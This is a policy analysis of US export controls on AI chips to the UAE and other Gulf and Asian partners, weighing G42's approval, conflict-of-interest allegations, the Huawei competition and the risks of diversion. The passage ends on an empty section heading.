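### A monitoring offer, and Pax Silica

In February 2026, G42 agreed to let the US government see how its data centers are used. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, told a congressional committee that the company would build a "common operating picture" that American officials could use to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in violation of US export rules. Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing describes a pilot using cryptographic tracking and real-time verification.

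Helberg hoped to extend the system to the other members of Pax Silica, a coalition led by the State Department. The coalition is meant to bring allied countries into American-led supply chains for AI technology and critical minerals, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*.

This was the first step that dealt mainly with detectability. If it works, Washington would no longer have to rely on occasional visits. But G42 is building the system that will monitor it, and Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected that this lets the company shape standards to suit its own purchases. The system's usefulness depends largely on whether American officials receive raw usage data or a summary the company prepares.

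### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 made two separate changes, and a lot of the commentary ran them together.

First, BIS improved the UAE's general status by removing it from D:3 and D:4 and adding it to A:5. The removal ended some restrictions on chemical, biological and missile-related goods. Americans can now service, finance and ship goods for certain Emirati missile and drone projects without a license, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) explains. The addition to A:5 opened License Exception STA to approved recipients for items including military equipment, commercial satellites and some semiconductor packaging tools. Steptoe adds that the State Department had made no matching change to its separate arms rules.

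Second, BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, except for a list of approved recipients. Moving the UAE to A:5 would normally have ended the requirement for the whole country.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other items under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
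| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval lapses on April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | No | No | BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications |
| Other companies | No | No | Can ask BIS for approval |

The armed forces have some of the widest access on this list, although the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in 2024. Excluding state-owned companies keeps out e&, the telecom company that works with Huawei, unless BIS approves it by name.

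A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in ordinary license reviews, have no stated role. Thirty days is a short time to inspect a data center, trace its owners and check its customers, especially for a company that BIS does not already know. BIS sets no minimum security standard for applicants and doesn't explain how G42 and Core42 qualified.

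The sharpest disagreement is about the security conditions on earlier sales. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without those conditions, because Washington imposed them through licenses the company no longer needs. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and said the change would make AI more secure, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

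The rule isn't a general waiver, as Squire Patton Boggs points out, and BIS's restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply. But Just Security has the better of the argument about G42. Its entry on the approved list has no limit on quantity and no security or reporting conditions. The November 2025 conditions presumably still cover the chips that G42 bought under that license, and the company may have made other promises in private. For new purchases, BIS's main visible hold over G42 is the expiry date. (A separate rule in November 2026 put some remote use by Chinese companies back under license.)

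### Whether G42 will become an American company

BIS says in the notice that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply for approval like anyone else. The binding text is slightly stricter, because it ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS acts. Even if they do become U.S. companies, they seem to need BIS to act for their approval to continue. The notice doesn't define "U.S. companies," which could mean companies headquartered in the United States or companies with mostly American owners.

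Emirati officials have reportedly promised both an American legal identity and majority American ownership. According to TNW and Century Financial, Bloomberg reported in early September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

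A sale would be hard to arrange. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and the company runs sensitive projects, including a national genomics program. American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already hold minority stakes in G42, but those stakes did not secure permanent access for the company.

American ownership would give US authorities more power over the company's managers and records, and American owners would risk prosecution at home if they ignored a violation. But the servers, most of the staff and the local government would stay the same. An engineer in Abu Dhabi who could copy model weights before the ownership change could still copy them afterward. If Washington makes majority ownership the test, it will be judging companies by something much easier to check than their security.

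### BIS's reasons compared with the formal tests

*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), puts defense first among the grounds for the UAE's upgrade and includes Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Few of the reasons BIS has given correspond to a formal test.

| Reason | Closest formal test | Relevance to protecting chips |
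|---|---|---|
| Major Defense Partner since 2024 | None requires it, though BIS also cited it when it promoted India | Some evidence of willingness |
| Support in the Iran war | Political alignment counts in decisions to share classified military information | Weak, because Iran is a different adversary |
| Largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a logistics hub | None | Gives smugglers more traffic to hide in |
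| Over $1 trillion invested in the United States | None | Gives the UAE something to lose |
| Its own export controls, and cooperation with a resident US officer | Regime membership, and the comparable-controls test for arms exports | Directly relevant to ability and detectability, but BIS publishes no results |

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* argues that India reached A:5 "by the same path," through Major Defense Partner status. This is only partly right, because BIS also cited India's membership in export control regimes, and the UAE belongs to none.

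On a more charitable reading, BIS may never have meant the upgrade to A:5 as a judgment that AI chips are safe anywhere in the country. A:5 mostly affects military and industrial goods, for which it is reasonable to consider a country's reliability as a defense partner, and BIS kept AI chips under a separate list of named recipients. On that reading, the important decision was to approve G42 and Core42, which BIS justifies only with general praise of their country.

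The timing suggests that the war mattered a great deal. According to TNW, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, approached the White House directly after the fighting began. The UAE clearly became more useful to Washington in those few months, while its export controls probably changed little.

### The conflict-of-interest allegation

Democrats in Congress have a different explanation. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, relying on press investigations, say that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front. The family of Steve Witkoff, the President's Middle East envoy, reportedly received at least $31 million.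 G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

In a second transaction, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also controls, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. When BIS promised in July 2026 to review MGX's applications favorably, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

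In February, the House Oversight Democrats (2026) had already asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate. They overstate the May 2025 agreement when they write that the President decided then to approve the export of 500,000 chips. The agreement was preliminary, and the first license for G42 covered far fewer chips.

Trump said that he did not know about the Emirati investment and that "my sons are handling that," according to Crypto News Navigator. Helberg gave a fuller answer at the February hearing. He denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China after thorough due diligence. No investigation has found that anyone acted improperly.

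The public evidence shows a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the investment changed a decision. Helberg's defense fits the November 2025 approvals fairly well, because Humain got the same number of chips on the same day and the Senate Democrats' report alleges no Saudi stake in World Liberty. The defense fits the July rule less well, because BIS upgraded only the UAE and singled out MGX in one sentence without giving a reason. The war could explain the upgrade, but it does little to explain why BIS favored an investment firm.

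If true, the allegation would make G42's approval poor evidence that anyone in Washington had examined the risk and found it acceptable, but it would not mean that the UAE will let chips reach China.

### Saudi Arabia, Israel and Malaysia

The UAE has gained more than Saudi Arabia. Companies from both countries received the same approval in November 2025, but Saudi Arabia's marks of concern were unchanged in August 2026, so the Saudi company Humain still needed a license for any chips beyond its first 35,000. Humain says it wants 600,000. Saudi Arabia has kept warmer ties to Chinese firms than the UAE has, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Those ties could justify some of the difference, but BIS has not given them as a reason.

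Just Security says that the July rule favors the UAE over Israel, which is true for military and other sensitive goods. But most Israeli buyers could already get AI chips without a license, and most companies in the UAE still could not. Just Security expects both Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for the UAE's terms, though neither had received better terms by August.

The 2023 requirement did not apply to Malaysia, which also avoided the Diffusion Rule's quota when Washington dropped the rule. So for most of the country's data center boom, a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips with no license and no published security conditions, while G42 was removing Huawei hardware and negotiating over monitoring. That ended only with the license requirement of November 2026.

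## The case for relying on these partners

David Sacks, who helped lead the talks on the 2025 Gulf deals as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has argued bluntly for relying on partners. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he called leaks to China "certainly a concern that we have to take seriously." But he thought refusing to partner with Gulf countries was more dangerous, because it would "drive them into the arms of China."

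Supporters of relying on the UAE and Saudi Arabia argue that both countries are building their economic plans on American chips and would lose those chips if Washington caught them helping China. They add that the machines are too big to disappear unnoticed and that American companies will run most of them. If Washington refuses to sell, they say, Huawei will supply these countries instead, and the United States will lose the influence it has as the supplier.

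Many of the people who make this argument would profit from the sales. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia have both pushed for looser limits on friendly countries. G42 and Core42 are the buyers. Analysts who don't sell chips also make the argument, including Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute and the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) says the Gulf deals raise real concerns, "but none that the US can't address."

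### What a partner would lose

Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in October 2026 that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. A country with that plan needs a steady supply of new chips. Soliman points out that an AI chip performs at its peak only briefly before the next generation replaces it. A partner that lost access to new chips would keep its existing machines but fall behind within a few years, so Washington would still have leverage over it after the first big delivery.

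To qualify as a partner, G42 also reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centers, according to Lawfare, a national security law site. G42 can't recover that money however it behaves in future, so that alone isn't much of a deterrent to misconduct. The expense matters mainly because returning to Chinese suppliers would mean buying the equipment again.

### When the threat is enough

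Whether these stakes keep a partner honest depends on four quantities:

- G, what the partner gains from a leak
- L, what it loses if Washington cuts off its chips
- p, the chance that Washington detects the leak
- c, the chance that Washington, having detected it, actually cuts the partner off

A partner that looks only at its own interest keeps faith if p × c × L is greater than G.

L is what the chips would have earned above their cost, plus the value of buildings and power plants that would stand idle, plus any damage to the rest of the relationship. It excludes the price of the chips, because a partner that can't buy them doesn't pay for them. For a country planning a five-gigawatt campus, L is very large. Suppose it is 20 times the gain from a leak. Then p × c has to exceed 5 percent. The percentages below are made up, but they show how much the answer can change.

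| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of a cut-off if caught | Expected loss (gain = 1, full loss = 20) | Does the partner keep faith? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers leave a flagship campus | 80% | 50% | 8 | Yes |
| The same, while Washington needs the partner in a war | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | No |
| A disguised Chinese customer rents chips | 5% | 50% | 0.5 | No |
| The same, with usage records open to US officials | 50% | 50% | 5 | Yes |

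Sacks and others tend to talk about L, the part of the calculation that most favors their case. But a large L has little effect if p or c is close to zero. The argument is therefore fairly strong for chips that leave a well-known site and much weaker for remote access.

The condition also suggests that Washington may do better with a smaller penalty that it would actually impose. In the wartime case, if the partner would lose 4 from a one-year suspension, rather than 20 from a complete cut-off, and Washington would impose the suspension half the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6. That is enough to deter the leak, although the threat of a cut-off was not.

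Partners also need to benefit from following the rules. If the chips don't arrive even when a partner complies, it has less to lose by breaking them. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in May 2026 that Washington had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to the UAE and that none had arrived (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*). Soliman, speaking at the same event, called uncertainty in American policy the bigger problem. He has asked the Commerce Department to set a timetable for deliveries, which he presents as help for investors. A timetable would also give partners a stronger incentive to comply.

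This argument assumes that whoever could leak the chips would also bear the loss. That is roughly true in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser chairs G42. It is mostly false in Singapore and Malaysia, where a private broker would keep the profit and the rest of the country would bear the penalty. In those countries, the threat works only if it gets the government to police its brokers, which the government must be able as well as willing to do.

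### Whether Washington would cut off an ally

Recent events in Asia show that supply can stop quickly. Nvidia halved its list of Asian buyers in July 2026 and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*. In November it halted all shipments to Southeast Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Governments there now know that friendly relations with Washington do not guarantee deliveries. But the halt affected both careful and careless buyers, so it is weaker evidence that Washington would single out a partner it caught breaking the rules.

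The UAE would be harder to punish, because the same ties that give it so much to lose would make Washington reluctant to act. Iran launched thousands of drone and missile strikes against the country after the war began in February 2026, and Helberg publicly praised the UAE's courage. Its ambassador said in March that the $1.4 trillion investment plan would stay on track and might speed up. Cutting the UAE off completely would also hurt the American companies that are putting their own chips there.

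Washington could take the narrower step of letting G42's approval lapse in April 2027 while Microsoft and the other American companies kept theirs. That is probably its most credible threat.

### Heavy racks and American operators

According to *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025), Sacks said that AI chips sit in racks that are "eight feet tall and weigh two tons," though people talk as if a smuggler could carry them in a briefcase. The racks "don't walk out doors," he said, and he thought it very easy to check that they were still in place. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should."

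They have a point about the newest hardware at a known site. Nvidia's current standard rack holds 72 AI processors, so the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 would fill about 490 racks, or about 970 if each GB300 counts as two processors. One person could count either number in a day. But companies also sell AI chips in much smaller servers, and a smuggler can take delivery of those before they reach a data center. In March 2026, the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people, alleging that they had sent "massive quantities of servers" to China, which would mean that the servers' weight did little to stop them.

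The May 2025 essay *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* makes two further objections to Sacks. A dishonest operator could replace the real chips with dummies and leave the racks standing. Counting racks also does not address remote access, which the essay describes as far more likely than physical diversion.

In March 2026, Sacks offered a different kind of evidence, saying that if Emirati data centers were serving China, "I don't think they would be getting bombed right now by ..." The attacks show which side Iran thinks the UAE is on, but they are weak evidence of who uses the data centers. Iranian commanders are unlikely to know who rents computing time in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE's government may not know either.

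The presence of American companies is better evidence. About 80 percent of the chips in the planned UAE deal would go to American companies, according to Bloomberg figures cited in the same essay. OpenAI is to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE and help operate it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Its author supports chip controls on China and visited on a trip that the UAE embassy paid for. An American operator controls the customer accounts and usage records, and it faces prosecution at home if it breaks the rules. This raises the chance of detecting prohibited remote access, where the incentive argument is weakest, but it does little to protect the 20 percent of chips that would go to G42.

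### Whether refusal would help Huawei

Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports that Sacks believes the United States has limited time to establish itself in these markets before Huawei catches up. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that, after meeting the UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon in early 2025, he wrote that American companies still had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town." He later said that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost."

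Soliman is less concerned with market share than with a "compute marathon," which the country with the most computing power wins. He wants Gulf money and energy to add to the American side's total. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests that Washington could also use the sales as leverage to make Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services. Abu Dhabi's main platform for government services, TAMM, runs on cloud computing from the Chinese company Tencent. If Washington refused to supply a government, that government would have little reason to listen to such a request.

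The arms trade offers a partial precedent. The Carnegie Endowment found that China's limited arms sales to the Gulf follow a clear pattern, in which Beijing sells what Washington and its allies have explicitly refused to supply. That supports Sacks's basic point. But when the UAE wanted to depend less on American weapons, it mostly bought from Europe, and Carnegie saw little sign of a "dash to Beijing." Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia, so the main alternative for AI chips is Chinese.

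China's supply of AI chips appears limited. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would together match the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

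Huawei could not replace the planned Abu Dhabi campus at any price, because it does not make enough chips. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950. If the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary UAE agreement were B300s, replacing them would take about 3.4 million Ascend 950s, more than twice Huawei's entire output for 2026. Even replacing the 35,000 chips that G42 can already buy would take about 236,000.

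### What Huawei has offered, and who has bought

In 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*. One potential customer was the UAE's state AI university. Interest was limited, and nobody had completed a deal. Huawei also offered access to its better 910C chips over the cloud, because it did not have enough to export. Saudi Arabia's data authority was reportedly in advanced talks, according to *Huawei's AI Chip Play* on the investor site GuruFocus.

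Malaysia has come closest to buying Huawei's chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office then retracted the remark (Fortune, 2025). Sacks used the announcement to justify ending the Diffusion Rule. Domino Theory's *Malaysia's Retraction of Support for Huawei-Powered Sovereign AI Project* describes the retraction as a benefit of the administration's new approach. However, the Commerce Department had just warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules, and this threat may have influenced Malaysia as much as the prospect of easier sales of American chips.

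In September 2026, Malaysia was again leaning toward Huawei for a government AI project worth $494 million. According to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026), it would have been the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Washington objected. The Star's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reports that by December, Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

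This is some evidence against the claim that refusing to sell chips drives countries to Huawei, because most Malaysian companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips without a license at the time. The project's stated aim was greater control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). A government that wants to avoid depending on one foreign power may buy some Chinese chips even if Washington offers generous access to American ones. But the outcome does support the argument about influence, since American pressure won a share of a project that had been heading to Huawei.

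Huawei has offered Egypt's government 2,008 Ascend chips in data centers that would be ready in 12 months, and the State Department has tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. The deal would be Huawei's first major export of advanced AI chips, according to Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips*. But even if every chip in the offer is Huawei's best, G42's first approval was for more than 100 times as much computing power.

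### The critics' reply, and an answer to it

Critics conclude that the threat is mostly empty. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal* argues that China cannot make enough AI chips for itself, so each one it ships to the Gulf is "one less chip available in China." On that view, Washington has little reason to object if Huawei exports some. The critics also don't expect Huawei to catch up soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

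Huawei may not need to match Nvidia to win customers. Most governments want to run existing models on their own data rather than train the world's best one, and a few thousand chips can be enough. How fast a model runs often depends more on how quickly the chip can read its memory than on how quickly it can calculate. Epoch estimates that the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 may offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Beijing could also decide that having Egypt as an ally justifies sending it 2,000 chips, even during a shortage at home.

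The shortage may also ease. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the main Chinese chip factories would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, leaving memory as the constraint. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would equal 12 million to 18 million H100s. That is well below what Nvidia will be producing by then, but it is more than half of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026 and would leave plenty to export. Data centers and the software written for them last for years, so a government that builds around Huawei now may stay with it.

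This argument is strongest for small national projects in countries such as Egypt and Malaysia. It is much weaker for the Gulf's giant campuses, although Sacks made it mainly to defend them. Huawei cannot offer anything comparable there before 2030, so Washington could have insisted on stricter security terms without much risk of losing the sale.

China's shortage of AI chips also changes the incentive to leak. A partner with no good alternative to Nvidia has more to lose if the United States cuts it off, so it is more careful. But Chinese companies that can't get enough chips at home will pay more for smuggled or rented ones. For the Emirati government, the risk of being cut off probably matters more than the extra money. A broker in Singapore or Malaysia has no national AI plan to protect, so the shortage mainly raises the price he can charge.

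## The case against relying on them

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, make the fullest case against relying on the Gulf states. In *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they wrote that no amount of American technology or investment would make the UAE and Saudi Arabia "fully trustworthy partners." In 2026 they and Andrew Leber, a political scientist, wrote the Just Security article criticizing the UAE's upgrade. Leading members of the House Select Committee on China, several senators and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, make overlapping arguments.

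Critics argue that the Gulf states profit from good relations with both the United States and China and will not give up either. They add that the people who set that policy also run the companies that promise to guard the chips. In their view, Washington becomes less able to punish a breach as more American computing moves to the Gulf, and by exempting G42 from licensing, it has given up the conditions it used to attach to sales.

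The same critics also object that both governments spy on people, that American companies will build abroad what they should build at home, and that Iran can hit the data centers. (Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in March 2026 and were still down that summer.) These may be good reasons to build elsewhere, but they would apply even if neither country dealt with China, so they have little bearing on whether China would get the technology.

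### Profiting from both powers

Emirati officials have been fairly open about the first step. Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, quotes Omran Sharaf, an assistant minister for science and technology, as saying that other countries were trying to learn from the "UAE model" of navigating the rivalry, and that those who navigate it best "get the most out of the opportunities that are there globally." In February 2025, while the UAE was asking the United States for more chips, 140 senior Emirati officials went to China to discuss investments, including in emerging technology. The delegation included Mubadala, a state investment fund that owns part of G42.

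Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think Saudi Arabia may be even less reliable. China is its largest trading partner and biggest oil customer, and Saudi Arabia is a dialogue partner in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that China leads. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, said in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* that Gulf governments would keep "hedging their bets" and would not abandon either the United States or China.

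Adamson takes Sharaf's remark to mean that the UAE might eventually side with China if it decided Chinese technology was better, but Sharaf said only that a country can benefit from both. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also put a lot of weight on China's silence when G42 dropped Huawei, since Beijing usually protests when a country shuns Chinese technology. Emirati officials may have privately reassured Beijing that it would lose little, but Beijing may instead have decided not to quarrel with a major trading partner over one customer.

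### A company's promise and a ruler's policy

Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, also chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Managers at an ordinary company would have to worry about their own government if they broke a promise to protect American chips, but the official best placed to investigate G42 is its own chairman. G42 is therefore likely to keep its promises only as long as he maintains his current policy toward Washington.

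G42's divestment from China shows that a company can give up its Chinese investments while the same person keeps control of them. G42 agreed to divest, but Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the investments had gone to Lunate, which Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. American officials had doubts about his two roles. In 2025 they were weighing whether to sell chips directly to a company he owned, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Middle East Eye.

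Supporters of the sales count this concentration of power in the UAE's favor, because whoever allowed a leak would also bear the loss. They have a point, since a ruler who wants the chips kept safe can order it. But if he changed his mind, no independent prosecutor could stop him and probably no newspaper would report it. So concentrated power makes the UAE's willingness matter more and a failure harder for Washington to detect. None of this applies to Singapore or Malaysia, where the main worry is private brokers.

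### What the host gains

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare relying on the Gulf for computing power to relying on it for oil, which distorted American foreign policy for half a century. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that if American companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models, the sales would give the Saudis and Emiratis "immense long-term leverage."

A data center in Abu Dhabi depends on the host country for electricity, land, permits, visas and air defense. The host government could hinder an American operator without interfering with the chips, for instance by delaying a power connection. The operator would then have a reason to lobby Washington against any confrontation. This is partly an objection to offshoring in general, but it also applies to China, because a host that Washington cannot risk upsetting can be careless about who uses the chips.

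The critics' point undercuts the supporters' main argument, that a partner with more chips has more to lose. Suppose that a partner with a modest campus faces an 80 percent chance of detection, a 50 percent chance that Washington then cuts it off, and a loss of 20 if that happens. Its expected loss is 8. If the campus were five times as big, the loss would be 100, but Washington might depend on it so much that the chance of a cut-off fell to 5 percent. The expected loss would then be 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4, half as much as before, even though the partner had five times as much at stake. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how quickly Washington's resolve weakens as the campus grows.

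For now, the dependence would be modest. If the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary UAE agreement were all B300s, each with the computing power of about two and a half H100s, they would equal 1.25 million H100s. That is less than 6 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and American companies would run most of the UAE chips. A single company could be much more exposed, though, and OpenAI is due to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE.

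The comparison with oil is also imperfect. Only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, according to Lawfare, so a host that interfered with a data center would risk losing access to the next generation of chips. American companies could also rebuild the capacity at home, where connecting a 100-megawatt data center takes about two years by Just Security's estimate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that Washington had the stronger bargaining position in 2025, and they advised using it before approving large sales.

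In a letter to the Commerce Secretary published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, warned against letting partners become "independent centers of frontier AI development that could constrain American options." A country that can train its own leading models needs American ones less and has less reason to accept American conditions.

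### What a license carried

Just Security says license conditions also limited Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, but G42's new purchases are not subject to those conditions. The article concludes that Washington now has "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf.

Many legal restrictions still apply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, lists the rules against dangerous end uses and end users, and the bans on conspiracy, evasion and helping others commit violations. General Prohibition 10 also forbids dealing in a controlled item while knowing of a past, present or future violation. "Knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so an American supplier with strong reason to think G42 is passing servers to China must stop shipping.

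But a license required the buyer to satisfy BIS before the chips moved, while these prohibitions rely on BIS or the supplier to notice that something has gone wrong. The July rule's requirement that BIS approve every end user also did little to prevent remote access, because the rules generally treated a server's operator as its user, even when someone else rented time on it. In November 2026, the remote access rule brought some of that use back under license. So Just Security's most specific warning applies less than it did in the summer, but its point about visibility still applies.

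In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made a related complaint. She asked how BIS would prevent diversion when companies could use License Exception STA without license applications or end-use documentation. Her letter overstates the change, because companies using STA still have to exchange certifications, keep records and report shipments to the government. She also wrote that G42 would get "other sensitive U.S. technology" without a license, but BIS has not approved G42 for STA. G42 instead receives AI chips under a plain exemption that apparently requires none of STA's paperwork, so the gap for those chips is wider than she suggested.

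Her letter also cites a Politico report that the White House overruled career staff who had warned that the technology could reach China. If the report is right, officials whose job was to assess the risk thought it was too high.

The remaining rules depend on BIS enforcement. Warren complained in another letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on July 30, that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. She also said it had published only four regulatory updates in 2026, the lowest number in 24 years. Although the remote access rule shows that BIS can still act, this is a poor time to replace conditions set in advance with enforcement after the fact.

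### Whether hedging predicts leaking

The weakest step in the argument is from trading with China to leaking to it. A government can please Beijing by selling it oil, buying its telecom equipment or investing in its companies, all of which are safer than handing over American chips. A country that wants to stay on good terms with both powers also has a reason to keep their technology apart, since one serious leak could ruin its relations with Washington. None of these critics compares countries to see whether those that trade more with China leak more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called such fears "naïve," according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*, though his company has a large interest in the outcome.

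Still, hedging probably predicts some lapses in enforcement. A hedging government would be unlikely to let thousands of servers leave a well-known campus, but it might avoid asking who is behind a shell company that rents computing time, because that would please China and the United States might never notice. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing about remote access and lax vetting than about physical diversion.

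Evidence of military or technical cooperation is more relevant than trade figures. The best examples are the Emirati air force's exercises in China and an unconfirmed report that G42 had passed technology to Huawei. The report, based on American intelligence from 2022, prompted FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). The Emirati government estimates that the UAE's non-oil trade with China grew 34 percent between 2021 and 2023, but that growth shows almost nothing about how the UAE guards a data center.

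### Allies that trade with China

Heavy trade with China cannot by itself make a country an unreliable partner, even on Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's view. They call Australia a "far more reliable" place to build data centers, yet China is Australia's largest trading partner, and the UAE's largest outside the oil trade. Ruling out countries that trade heavily with China would exclude some of America's closest allies.

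Other critics would restrict countries for specific military, intelligence and cloud ties to China, but not for trading with it. In a letter reported in Axios' *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025), Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, proposed two "clear redlines." The first would deny advanced American chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base or regularly hosts Chinese forces or intelligence capabilities. The second would restrict access to the weights of powerful closed models for any country that hosts Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

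These rules are much easier to defend than a test based on trade, but they don't separate countries neatly. The Emirati exercises in Xinjiang would not break the first rule, because they took place in China. The UAE could break the second because of Huawei's cloud platform with e&, but Singapore would break it too, because Huawei runs cloud data centers there.

In his 2025 letter, Moolenaar also proposed that no country outside U.S. treaty alliances host more than 10 percent of the computing power used to train the world's most advanced models. The cap would cover Taiwan and Israel, which have no mutual defense treaty with the United States. Turkey would be exempt as a NATO member, even though the Entity List includes Turkish entities.

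Treaty allies have also leaked technology, so an alliance does not guarantee that technology will be protected. The better reason to treat South Korea or Australia differently from the UAE is that their prosecutors, courts and newspapers are independent of the companies that hold the technology, and can expose wrongdoing even if those companies don't report it.

Washington's own sales to China complicate the arguments on every side of this debate. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that Chinese companies had bought an undisclosed number of Nvidia's H200 chips. A smuggled H200 matters less if Chinese companies can buy the same chip legally, but the GB300s approved for the Gulf are a generation newer. FDD's position is consistent, since its *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) called the sales to China a serious risk too.

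### What the critics would still allow

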